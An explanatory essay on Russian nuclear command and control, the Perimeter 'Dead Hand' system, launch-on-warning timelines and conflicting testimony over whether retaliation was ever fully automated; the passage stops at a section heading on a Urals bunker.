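# Russia and human control over nuclear use: Perimeter, Poseidon and the pledges to keep humans in charge

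## How Russia decides on nuclear use, and what human control means

Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, and each keeps part of its force ready to launch within minutes. Both governments have promised, in different words, that people will decide whether to use those weapons. Russia's promise is newer than Perimeter, popularly called the "Dead Hand", a system its forces have had since the 1980s for sending launch orders after a nuclear attack has cut off the leadership. Can a state promise human control over nuclear use and also prepare for retaliation when its leaders are dead?

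Whether humans control Russia's nuclear use depends on what "control" covers, and governments have not agreed on one meaning. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Russia did not join them, though in 2026 it stated separately that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Judging either statement requires knowing which steps lie between a warning and a launch, and who or what takes them. This section starts with the ordinary chain of command, which Russia would use if its president were alive and its communications were working.

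### From the sensor to the missile

Specialists call the whole system of sensors, command posts, people and communication links nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Outsiders know the Russian version only in outline. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig, says in a note that there is "almost no information" about the Russian system. The fullest recent account is Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), much of which describes Soviet procedure. He infers that the basics have survived but says details may have changed.

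Infrared satellites would detect an attack first, from the heat of the missile engines, followed by radars along Russia's borders. The retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) explained in *Stabilizing Decisions* that the satellites could show where the missiles had taken off and how large the attack was, but not where it was heading. Leaders can decide on a launch only after the radars supply the trajectories.

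Computers turn these data into an alarm and grade it, from a single target up to a massive launch. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher and former Soviet air force officer, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that the shift from one threat level to the next happens automatically. An operator can report over a separate channel that the alarm looks wrong and argue for blocking it. The chief designers wanted operators to do little more than that, because they thought an operator had less training than the experts who had written and tested the algorithm, and might be upset.

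The alarm then travels up through the command posts of the early-warning and air defence forces to the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body. Officers along the way probably have to confirm it, though Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may go straight up automatically, with human assessments following. Terminals called Krokus show senior officers the scale of the attack and the projected impact areas. In a surprise attack, the same signal would also activate Kazbek, the communications system that links the leadership to the nuclear forces. The president's portable Kazbek terminal is the Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase".

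The next step is a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would almost certainly all take part. They first decide whether to give a "preliminary command", which connects the links needed to carry out a launch order. In peacetime, Russian combat systems are physically incapable of executing such an order. Podvig observes that the threshold for giving the preliminary command is not prohibitively high, because it launches nothing. In the Soviet procedure, the General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leadership could give the launch order. The leaders could also decide to do nothing, for instance if a single missile looked like an accident.

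Another safeguard restrains the people in command, evidently because the designers worried as much about a rash leader as about a faulty computer. The 2001 chapter describes a system in which the supreme commander (today the president) cannot give a launch order until the early-warning system has produced a "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there would be no such signal, so staff at the central command post would have to generate one by hand, on orders from both the president and the defence minister.

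The launch order contains a code that proves it authentic, a code for the chosen plan of attack, and the codes that release the weapons. It goes down the chain to missile crews, and through relay stations to submarines and bombers. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Podvig reports that only one followed it, while the others recognised a mistake. Although this was not a launch order, it shows that people in the middle of the chain can catch a mistaken order. Newer equipment may remove some of these people from the chain. Ryabikhin describes a generation of command systems, due for introduction after 2016, that can send combat orders directly to the launchers.

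### Who has to agree

Published accounts conflict on how many people must authorise a launch. Ryabikhin writes that three people have briefcases and that permission takes effect when command posts receive codes from at least two of them. According to the magazine Russian Life (2025), the president gives the main authorisation, which must be confirmed from both of the other terminals. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, says the president has final authority and calls the extra briefcases "a bit of a mystery". *Strategic Command and Control*, an older page from the same organisation, claims that the General Staff holds the codes and could start an attack with or without political permission.

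Although people authorise the launch in all these accounts, the accounts are partly about different things. The General Staff's physical possession of the codes gives it the ability to launch, but not necessarily the right. If Ryabikhin's rule holds literally, the minister and the chief of the General Staff could release weapons without the president. That would be a sensible precaution against the president's death, though it fits poorly with a rule that the president decides. Podvig concludes that no reliable information exists on who must be on the call, but that the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

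### What the 2024 doctrine permits

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) sets out the public rules. It is the English text of a doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024. Under point 20, the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Point 16 adds the principle of centralised command over their use. None of the 26 points covers what happens if the president is dead or out of reach. But point 13 requires forces that can inflict unacceptable damage "under any circumstances", a phrase surely meant to include the loss of the president.

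Point 19 names five conditions that allow the president to order the use of nuclear weapons but do not oblige him to.

- Russia receives reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking its territory or its allies.
- An adversary uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies, or against Russian forces and facilities abroad.
- An adversary acts against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.
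- Conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- Russia receives reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial vehicles, and these cross its border.

The fourth condition was stricter in the 2020 text, which required a conventional attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, Artur Kacprzyk (2024) dates that wording to 2010, notes that it covered only Russia, and interprets the change as lowering the declared threshold. The fifth condition was added in 2024. The first, on ballistic missiles, was already in the 2020 version.

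The first and fifth conditions matter most for human control, because both start from sensor data and can be met before anything has exploded. The doctrine does not define "reliable" or specify who certifies the data. Podvig accepts that the wording suggests Russia might launch on warning alone. But he cautions that Moscow may have chosen the wording to make an attacker less sure of the outcome, and that it does not necessarily describe Moscow's preferred plan. Point 16 of the doctrine gives him some support, because it lists an adversary's uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of deterrence.

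### How many minutes a leader has

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) puts the flight time of strategic missiles at 15 to 30 minutes, but a leader has only part of that time to decide. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) calculates timelines for an American strike on Moscow. Missiles from a submarine close to Russia would arrive in about 15 minutes or less. In most of the scenarios, Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from both satellites and radars until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. American leaders facing a Russian strike would have confirmation from both 20 to 25 minutes before impact, because their radars detect missiles earlier in flight and Russian submarines stay farther away.

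Russia's 10 to 17 minutes must cover the conference call, both commands and the missile launch, which leaves a few minutes for thought at best. These figures are twenty years old, and Russia has since built new radars and begun replacing its satellites. Podvig's more recent paper suggests this changes little, because satellites can independently confirm an attack but do not give the leadership more time.

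Putin has spoken as though launch on warning were the plan. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), he told a forum in Sochi in October 2018 that Russia would strike only once convinced that an attack was on its way, and that this "happens within seconds". He was referring to the time needed to detect an attack, not the time to deliberate. In remarks carried by TASS, the state news agency, he described hundreds of Russian missiles in the air in response to a detected launch. His term for the response, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, is ambiguous. The Kremlin's translators chose "reciprocal counter strike", while the analysis site Russia Matters preferred "counter-strike on warning". In Soviet usage, the term could also mean a launch made after the first warheads had landed but before the rest arrived.

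That second meaning applies to retaliation after impact, or launching only after confirming nuclear explosions on one's own territory. The Soviet Union adopted this posture after a high-level review that began in the late 1960s. Originally, the country would wait until the attack was over and retaliate with whatever survived, so the time available depended on how long its command posts and communication links lasted. From the early 1980s, Soviet planners also prepared to launch while the attack was still arriving, which again leaves only a short window. If submarine missiles hit Moscow after 15 minutes and missiles from the American mainland need 30, there are roughly 15 minutes between the first explosions and the last chance to launch many of the silo-based missiles.

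*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* treats launch on warning as the main Soviet option, but Podvig now argues that Soviet planners considered and rejected it. He bases this later view on interviews and documents, and it is consistent with Soviet expectations of heavy losses. One Soviet paper assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

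Waiting leaves the leadership vulnerable to a decapitating strike, an attack meant to kill leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. In such a strike on Moscow, they might have 10 minutes or fewer between a confirmed warning and their deaths.

One remedy is predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. Russian procedure appears to include a version of it. According to the 2001 chapter, a central or reserve command post may launch on its own codes only if equipment confirms that contact with the supreme commander is gone, detectors record nuclear explosions on national territory, and the supreme commander has already given permission, probably along with the preliminary command. The president then uses the minutes available to decide about a situation that has not yet happened. How much time the officers at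 the reserve post would have, or would take, is not public.

All of this affects strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state has reason to strike first, in a crisis or otherwise, or to race for new arms. A leader who fears losing the missiles, or the ability to command them, within minutes has a reason to launch early. Dvorkin therefore proposed that the Russian and American presidents jointly renounce launch on warning, even though neither could verify the other's word. The main difficulty with such promises, which Podvig had already raised in 2006, is that they leave the technical capability in place, so a leader facing a serious enough alarm could reverse the promise on the spot. The same objection applies to pledges of human control.

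### Five points at which a person can be in control

The usual terms for human control come from debates about autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 described a human in the loop as an operator who must select and authorise specific targets. A human on the loop can stop an automated action but need not approve it. In a fully automated system, the human is out of the loop. These terms suit a single weapon better than a chain of command, where they have to be applied to each step separately because a person may be in the loop at one step and absent from the next.

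| Point of control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the warning | An officer must judge the alarm genuine before it goes further | The alarm goes up by itself, but an officer can block it | The alarm goes up and nobody can block it |
| Authorising use | A person must give the order | The system will issue the order unless a person stops it | The system issues the order once its conditions hold |
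| Sending the order | Officers must check the order and pass it on | The network relays the order, but officers can halt it | The network relays the order and nobody can halt it |
| Launching | A crew must act before the weapon leaves | The launcher fires on receipt, but a crew can prevent it | The launcher fires on receipt, with no crew able to intervene |
| Recalling or aborting | The weapon goes on to its target only if a person confirms | The weapon goes on unless a person calls it back | Nobody can call the weapon back |

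The degree of human control differs at almost every stage of Russia's ordinary decision chain. During the assessment of warning, people are at most on the loop when the computer raises the threat level, since Ryabikhin describes operators as having a right to argue for blocking an alarm but not a veto. People are back in the loop when the leadership weighs what it has been told.

The doctrine has the president authorise nuclear use, so a person is plainly in the loop at that stage. Predelegation complicates this, although people are still involved. If an officer at a reserve post must still decide whether to launch, a human remains in the loop, but that officer may know little beyond the fact that contact with Moscow has been lost. If the post must launch once the three requirements are met, the last real human judgment was the president's, made before anything had exploded. Either arrangement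 could count as "human control" in a diplomatic text.

Sending the order and launching the weapons are the easiest steps to automate. Crews are part of the ordinary launch chain, but the 2001 chapter describes silo missiles that could launch on Perimeter's signal with no action by the duty crew. A fully informed person could therefore authorise a strike and machines could carry out every later step.

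People have the least control over recall. Bombers can turn back, but ballistic missiles cannot, as far as anyone outside the system knows. Ryabikhin writes that newer Russian command equipment can assign targets to some missiles in flight, which would imply a link to them after launch, but he mentions no way to abort one. The practical chance to stop a missile strike comes earlier, between the preliminary command and the launch order.

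## Perimeter and how it was designed to work

Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that missiles could still be launched if the leaders died after giving the preliminary command but before giving the launch order. In the best-documented version, the leadership switches the system on during a crisis, and sensors then monitor national territory for nuclear explosions. If they detect explosions and the links to the General Staff fail, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

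Some officials who ought to know described Perimeter differently, as a system that needed no crew. The dispute concerns a single step in the sequence, the one at which someone decides whether to retaliate.

Almost everything public about the design comes from a handful of retired Soviet insiders. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) draws on interviews with several of them, conducted for the Pentagon. Another, Colonel Valery Yarynich, worked on the system and later described it to journalists, chiefly David Hoffman, who wrote the 2009 arms race history *The Dead Hand*. Official sources have disclosed next to nothing about how Perimeter works, and Ryabikhin warns that much of what circulates is rumour.

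### The fear of losing Moscow first

General Varfolomei Korobushin was deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that runs the land-based missiles, and was responsible for their control systems. He told Hines that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that virtually all the Soviet interviewees thought the United States was preparing a first strike. They add that American war plans consistently included an option to attack first on warning of Soviet preparations. That option was different from a plan for an unprovoked attack, but no Soviet officer could safely rely on the difference.

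American missiles were also becoming accurate enough to threaten hardened targets such as silos and command posts, whereas earlier submarine missiles had been useful mainly against cities. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, gives a Soviet estimate that better accuracy and other factors had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

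The United States also moved some of its missiles closer to Moscow when it began stationing the Pershing II in West Germany in late 1983. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, puts the missile's flight time to Moscow at six minutes. Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

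By Korobushin's timetable, radar would confirm an attack from America about 14 minutes before the first impact. The leaders could then take more than 10 minutes to decide, because the order needed only 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. That is tight but workable, whereas a missile that lands six minutes after take-off would kill the leaders before they had reached a decision.

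But Beudot, following Hoffman, dates the start of development to 1974, nearly a decade before the first Pershing IIs arrived, so the missile cannot explain why the project began. An older worry, that Soviet orders might not get through, fits the date better. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The rocket forces' own research institute put the figure at 10 percent. Kalashnikov complained to Hines that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

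General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine, told Hines and colleagues that Soviet engineers first made sure that nobody could launch a nuclear weapon without authority. Then they turned to "the opposite question", how to guarantee that the weapons would launch if the leaders ordered it. Their solution was to send the same command over many channels at once, by telephone and radio, and eventually by rocket.

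American policy added to the leaders' sense that they were personally targeted. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, a statement of nuclear strategy. According to Hines, American officials leaked its main points so that Soviet leaders would know that the missiles threatened what Washington believed they valued most, including their personal power. Politburo members were in fact far down the target list. When Hines asked Korobushin how the General Staff had taken the directive, the general replied that it would have been futile, then described the Dead Hand.

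The leader himself was another weak point, one that more cable could not fix. Burr and Savranskaya repeat a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader until 1982, "trembled" when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise. Igor Illarionov, a longtime aide to the defence minister Dmitrii Ustinov, recalled that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for a retaliatory launch, and that assembling the top officials to share it would have taken hours. With Perimeter, such a leader could press a button that, as Hoffman explained in a radio interview, amounted to delegating the decision to somebody else. Yarynich thought this would also make leaders less hasty, a claim that a later section examines.

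### From the first designs to combat duty

The Soviet Union had tried to speed up launch orders before Perimeter. An earlier network called Signal connected headquarters with the missile units, and by the mid-1970s a modernised version, Signal-M, had a button for launching missiles remotely. Beudot reports that during exercises many officers who received a launch order would call headquarters to check it. A command rocket does not need cables, because it transmits from high above the damage, and it can bypass the officers by sending its signal straight to the missiles.

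Accounts of when this work began differ by about ten years. Kataev told Hines that design of the command rockets started in the mid-1960s and that they were operational by the mid- to late 1970s. Korobushin said that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed something "similar but better" than America's flying command posts, but he did not say whether he meant the rockets. Beudot dates the start of development to 1974 and the system's entry into service to 1985.

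The two men may have been remembering an earlier generation of equipment. Hines treats the command rockets and their triggering mechanism as separate steps, so a simpler rocket system could have come first. But flight tests of Perimeter's own rocket appear to have begun only in 1979, which would make Kataev's date too early for that rocket at least. Kataev was speaking from memory, long after the event.

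The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith describes a command rocket taking off from Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. About forty minutes later, on the rocket's order, an R-36M intercontinental missile launched from a silo in Kazakhstan. A missile from the American mainland needs less than forty minutes to reach Russia, so an order sent on that timetable would come after much of the attack had landed. Perimeter's designers were planning for retaliation after impact, and the silos would have to survive until the signal came.

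Hoffman writes in his obituary of Yarynich (West Hawaii Today, 2012) that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, and Beudot gives the same year. According to Ryabikhin, the Russian Defence Ministry gives 1986 on its website. Both dates could be right, because complex military systems often enter service in stages. The difference does not affect the dispute over the crew.

### The sequence, from the switch to the silos

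Witnesses who disagree about much else agree that Perimeter does not stand ready to fire in normal times and that people must first activate it. Korobushin told Hines that the system was off and that the leadership would activate it only during a crisis. Hoffman writes, in a book quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, that "higher authority" would flip the switch if it feared a nuclear attack, a step he calls the "permission sanction". Duty officers would then rush to hardened concrete globes deep underground, known as *shariki*, or little spheres.

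The permission sanction is a form of predelegation. The leader has to give it early, because he may be killed before he can do so if he waits until he is certain that missiles are coming.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarises what Yarynich told Wired editor Nicholas Thompson. Once active, Perimeter would automatically monitor for nuclear blasts, using instruments that measured ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure, the sudden jump in air pressure from a blast. Danilevich mentioned only seismic activity strong enough to indicate a massive hit.

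How the equipment combines these readings matters more than which sensors it uses. An earthquake shakes the ground without producing a flash or radiation, so it should not fool Perimeter if the system requires several signs together, as Korobushin's word "combination" implies, but it might if any one sign is enough. The passage that Burr and Savranskaya quote on the automatic design joins the signs with "or", though that could be loose phrasing. When Hines asked Korobushin about earthquakes, he answered that the system was not on. That is reassuring about peacetime, but it doesn't address an earthquake during a crisis, when the system would be on.

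If the sensors indicate an attack, the equipment next checks automatically whether any link to the General Staff still works. According to Thompson's account for Wired, if the surviving links stay up and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter shuts itself down on the assumption that officials are alive and can order a counterattack themselves.

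A working link to the General Staff is better evidence that the leadership is alive than a dead link is that it has been killed. A bomb on the General Staff would silence the line, but so could damage to equipment along the way. Danilevich told Hines that the newest threat in 1992 was a very high-altitude nuclear burst, whose electromagnetic pulse can knock out control equipment. Such a burst could cut off leaders who were unharmed. The sensors guard against a peacetime fault, since a failed cable does nothing unless nuclear explosions accompany it. They do not help much if a limited nuclear attack and a communications failure happen together. Both conditions could then be met while the president was alive and trying to reach somebody.

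Once the system detects that these conditions are met, authority passes to the crew in the bunker, skipping the normal layers of command. No one decides on the transfer at that point, because the leader already did so by switching the system on. Beudot's paper and Hoffman's radio interview both describe a crew of three officers. The bunker's location is uncertain. Beudot places it under the Ural Mountains, while the American researcher Bruce Blair spoke in 1993 of bunkers south of Moscow and at backup sites.

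In Hoffman's version, the crew must then choose whether to launch the command rockets. The officers "could launch" on much the same three conditions that the 2001 chapter sets for a reserve command post: permission, explosions and silence from higher command. "Could" implies that they are permitted to launch, but leaves open whether they also have standing orders to do so and whether refusing would be a crime. In this design nothing flies until they act, so they can refuse by doing nothing. That places them in the loop rather than on it, in the terms used for the ordinary chain.

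Yarynich thought the crew might refuse to launch. Beudot cites his view that the crew was a "last layer of sanity", because officers might see no point in launching when half the globe was already destroyed. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button" once it had completed its short checklist. Hoffman's view seems better founded. The officers who ignored a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, and those who rang headquarters during exercises, were able to contact their superiors. The crew in the sphere cannot, because the loss of contact with Moscow is one of the reasons it has authority to launch. It knows very little beyond what the sensors report, so an officer could still refuse but would have few grounds other than conscience.

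If the crew does launch, machines do most of what remains. The command rocket is a modified missile of the UR-100 family, designated 15A11. Hines described the rockets as standing near clusters of missile silos but outside them, well concealed and protected against electromagnetic pulse. Their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, or about 3,400 pounds per square inch. Korobushin put the figure for ordinary Soviet missile silos at just over 100 kilograms per square centimetre. The designers evidently cared more about the survival of the command rockets than of any single weapon.

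Each rocket was linked to a particular group of launchers and would transmit to them from what Hines calls near space. Korobushin said the rockets would transmit from orbit, and Beudot said from thirty miles up. None of this would require a further decision. The silo missiles can launch on the signal without a duty crew. Ryabikhin writes that Perimeter serves all the nuclear forces and can order submarines to launch, but submarine crews would still have to carry out the order, and bombers need crews to fly them.

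Perimeter thus has people at two points. A leader operates the switch before any explosions, while he still has information. If explosions follow, the crew in the bunker must act with hardly any information.

### Did the Soviet Union ever remove the crew?

The rival account differs from this one almost entirely at the second of those points.

| Step | Version with a crew | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|
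| Switching the system on | The leadership | The leadership |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Sensors | Sensors |
| Checking for contact with the leadership | Equipment | Equipment |
| Receiving authority to launch | The bunker crew | Nobody |
| Launching the command rockets | The crew, which can refuse | The sensors' trigger |
| Broadcasting the order | Command rockets | Command rockets |
| Launching silo missiles | Equipment in the silos | Equipment in the silos |

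Korobushin is the main source for the right-hand column. On 10 December 1992 he told Hines that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if every command centre and every leader were gone. Light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets. "Thus, there was no need for anyone to push a button," he said, which seems to leave no role for a crew.

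Kataev supported him. Hines, relying on Kataev and other sources, writes that an automatic trigger was operational by the late 1970s and would ensure that the rockets launched even when human control had become impossible. Burr and Savranskaya point to two Western works that also held that Perimeter went into service with an automatic trigger, a 2002 book by the military historian Steven Zaloga and a 2003 newspaper article by Blair.

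Four days after Korobushin's interview, Danilevich gave Hines a very different answer. He said the Soviet Union had considered such systems, but they were dangerous and could cause an accidental nuclear war, so "this idea was rejected". He also thought them unnecessary, because modern early warning and missiles that could launch within seconds of an order left time to gather several decision makers. Mobile missiles and submarines, which an enemy could hardly destroy, would survive to retaliate in any case.

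The most specific denial came from Viktor Surikov, the deputy director of a leading missile research institute, who said he and his subordinates had designed the trigger. In the account Hines and colleagues recorded in September 1993, the trigger would have used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's director and the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry approved the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev turned it down, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Korobushin was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

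If that is right, Korobushin told an American in 1992 that Russia had a machine he had helped to stop. He may have been boasting to a former enemy, or simplifying his description of a system that did have a crew. It is also possible that Akhromeev rejected Surikov's trigger and that the military adopted somebody else's. Surikov would certainly know what happened to his own design, but he would not necessarily know what another institute built.

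Yarynich agreed with Danilevich and Surikov, calling the system only partly automatic. Hoffman, who relied on him, says the Soviets drew up a fully automatic version but decided it was crazy. ABC News, citing Thompson, likewise reports that the machine "wasn't totally automatic".

Blair's position is less clear because his account changed. In 1993, when he was at the Brookings Institution in Washington, the New York Times reported his description of an automated system that would itself send low-frequency signals to the rockets once sensors had registered an attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders had broken. By 2007 he was speaking of "semi-automatic retaliation". He may have learned something new or just chosen a more careful term. As an outsider, he had to reconstruct the system from what Russians told him. His changing account is therefore weak evidence of whether the system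 was fully automatic, and mostly shows how uncertain even a leading specialist was.

### How much weight the witnesses can bear

Yarynich probably knew the details of this system better than Korobushin did, although rank alone would favor Korobushin's account. Yarynich was a colonel assigned to make this particular system work, while Korobushin was a general responsible for the rocket forces' whole network of control systems. Hines credits Korobushin with ten years as first deputy chief of staff. Danilevich saw the matter from the General Staff, which would have to approve the concept, but he was a strategist and not an engineer.

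Counting the witnesses on each side is misleading because they are not independent. Hoffman and Thompson both depended on Yarynich, so the three are closer to one source than to three. On the other side, Hines and his colleagues tried to question officials separately so that they would not influence one another, but Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. When Kataev later confirmed that the trigger existed, he had already heard Korobushin say so. Surikov, by contrast, contradicted Kataev even though they worked at the same institute.

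The records are also limited. Korobushin's is a summary from notes of a conversation of about an hour, and Surikov's is also a summary. Danilevich's comes from a tape, but the transcriber could not make out some words in the passage about whether such a system existed. Danilevich is also inconsistent. A few minutes before saying the idea was rejected, he described a missile that would signal "automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons" after seismic evidence of a massive hit.

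Part of the conflict may be about the word "automatic". In that earlier passage, Hines told Danilevich that in the American system somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich agreed, and added that the rocket then sent its signal automatically. He could have meant that a person launches the command rocket and machines do everything afterwards, which is the version with a crew. The name "Dead Hand" adds to the confusion. Popular writers use it for all of Perimeter, but Surikov used it only for the automatic trigger, so he was not denying that Perimeter existed when he said the Dead Hand was never built.

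This reading does not fully account for Korobushin's statement that nobody needed to push a button, which covers launching the rockets as well as what they did in flight.

The version with a crew is nonetheless more likely to be the one that entered service. Surikov had good reason to be proud of his trigger, yet he reported its rejection and named the people who had approved it and the person who rejected it. The timing also fits his account. Hines inferred that the rejection came after Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, which would put it within months of the November test and of the system's entry into service. If so, the Soviet military's choice of a crew over a trigger would make no sense if a trigger had already been working since the late 1970s, as Hines reports from Kataev. But the date is Hines's guess, and Akhromeev had died in 1991, before anybody could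 ask him about it.

The testimony does not settle whether the equipment could work both with and without the crew. If a system's sensors already report to a bunker, it needs only one more connection to bypass the people inside, and no witness has shown that the Soviet Union never installed one. The crew's orders are also unclear. An officer strictly ordered to launch once three lights came on would be a human in the loop by any standard definition, but would differ from Surikov's trigger mainly in being able to disobey.

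Ryabikhin relays an unconfirmed report that artificial intelligence software runs the central complex. The insiders, however, describe a machine that compares sensor readings with fixed conditions, which engineers in the early 1980s could build without such software.

### The American rocket that did part of the same job

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio package on a Minuteman missile in place of the warhead. After a nuclear attack, the missile would launch and transmit orders to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Danilevich acknowledged this to Hines and colleagues: "you had it earlier and we built the same type of system."

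He was right about the rocket. Both countries understood that an attack could wreck cables and ground transmitters, and that a radio high above the atmosphere could still reach forces over a vast area. But the American rocket was a means of communication, and somebody with authority had to be alive and decide to launch it.

The United States prepared for decapitation mainly by trying to keep alive someone who could order a launch, for example by putting commanders in aircraft. Korobushin thought these aircraft carried a recording of the president's voice that would activate launch commands. If other Soviet officers believed this too, they may have seen Perimeter as catching up with the Americans rather than surpassing them.

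Perimeter added three things that came into play before the rocket took off: sensors to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded, a test of whether the leadership could still be reached, and a rule that gave a few officers authority over the whole surviving arsenal if it could not. The American system had no equivalent of these, at least in the accounts that Soviet and American participants compared in 1992.

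It is less certain that the two systems differed at the receiving end. Hines wrote in his thesis that the American rocket transmitted nuclear release messages, which suggests that crews would read them and then act. In his conversation with Danilevich, however, he said it gave launch signals to "automatic equipment". The first description fits better, because the American system was for communicating with a command whose bombers needed pilots. The Soviet side is clearer, because in the 1984 test the missile in Kazakhstan took off on the rocket's signal.

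## Perimeter since 1991

Russia inherited Perimeter in 1991, along with a command network that was wearing out, and it has almost certainly kept the system running since. The public evidence is thin, consisting of brief remarks by senior officers, one claim that Russia took the system off duty in 1995, and procurement records that journalists published in September 2026. Together these make it likely that Russia has modernised parts of the system, but they are much weaker evidence about whether machines now have a larger part in the launch decision.

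### Who says it still runs

According to Ryabikhin, General Sergei Karakaev told a Russian newspaper in 2011, as commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He had the best access of anyone who has spoken about the system and must have known whether this was true. He also had a motive to say yes regardless, since admitting that Russia's last means of retaliation had lapsed would weaken deterrence. But he could have declined to answer, so an outright lie seems unlikely.

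Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who led the missile forces' Main Staff from 1994 to 1996, said more in November 2018, though his knowledge was older. He told the weekly Zvezda that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved". When the interviewer asked whether it could guarantee retaliation, he replied that by the time it was activated Russia would have few means left, and could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, translates the news agency Interfax's report of the interview.

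Yesin's second remark sounds candid, because generals rarely volunteer the weaknesses of their own deterrent, but it also supported his argument. The United States had just announced that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of medium range. Yesin was warning that if American missiles of this kind returned to Europe, Russia would have to give up retaliation and plan to strike first, and that case is stronger if Perimeter would have little left to command. The commentator Viktor Murakhovsky objected that the United States was a long way from deploying such missiles. Having "few" left may also be enough, since Soviet planners had expected heavy losses and still counted on a devastating reply.

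Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, made the contrary claim in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda. According to a summary on the blog Russian Defense Policy, he wrote that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, at the insistence of its American "friends", as part of the START I arms reduction treaty. Russian Defense Policy puts a question mark after this claim, and it is unclear what access Timoshenko had to information about the system. He may have heard that Russia had retired one type of command rocket and concluded that it had retired the whole system.

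His description of the 1990s is easier to believe. Kazbek, the leadership's command network, reached the end of its service life in 1993. Its designers had used only Soviet parts, and after the break-up most of the microelectronics factories were in other countries. The rules forbade imported components, which might contain bugs, and hardly anyone who knew the system thoroughly remained. Perimeter dated from the same years and may have had similar trouble. If so, it could have stayed officially on duty through the decade without anyone being sure it would work.

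Russian state media returned to the subject in late September 2026, after the procurement records appeared. In *Expert Kazakov*, Nikolai Belkin (2026) quoted Alexander Kazakov, a political philosopher on a foreign policy council, who said that Perimeter has never been off, runs around the clock and "is modernised". On the same day, the military commentator Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok assured viewers that Russia would still retaliate if an enemy paralysed its leadership, as Yelizaveta Tyulyubaeva (2026) reported in *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of the Russian "Perimeter" System*. Neither man showed any inside knowledge, and both were plainly addressing foreign adversaries as well as Russians.

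State outlets disagreed about the modernisation. In *Secret Bunker, "Dead Hand" and New Russian Nuclear Weapons*, written for Sputnik's Serbian service, Olivera Ikodinović (2026) dismissed the Western reports of a renovated bunker and a reactivated system as untrue.

### The bunker in the Urals

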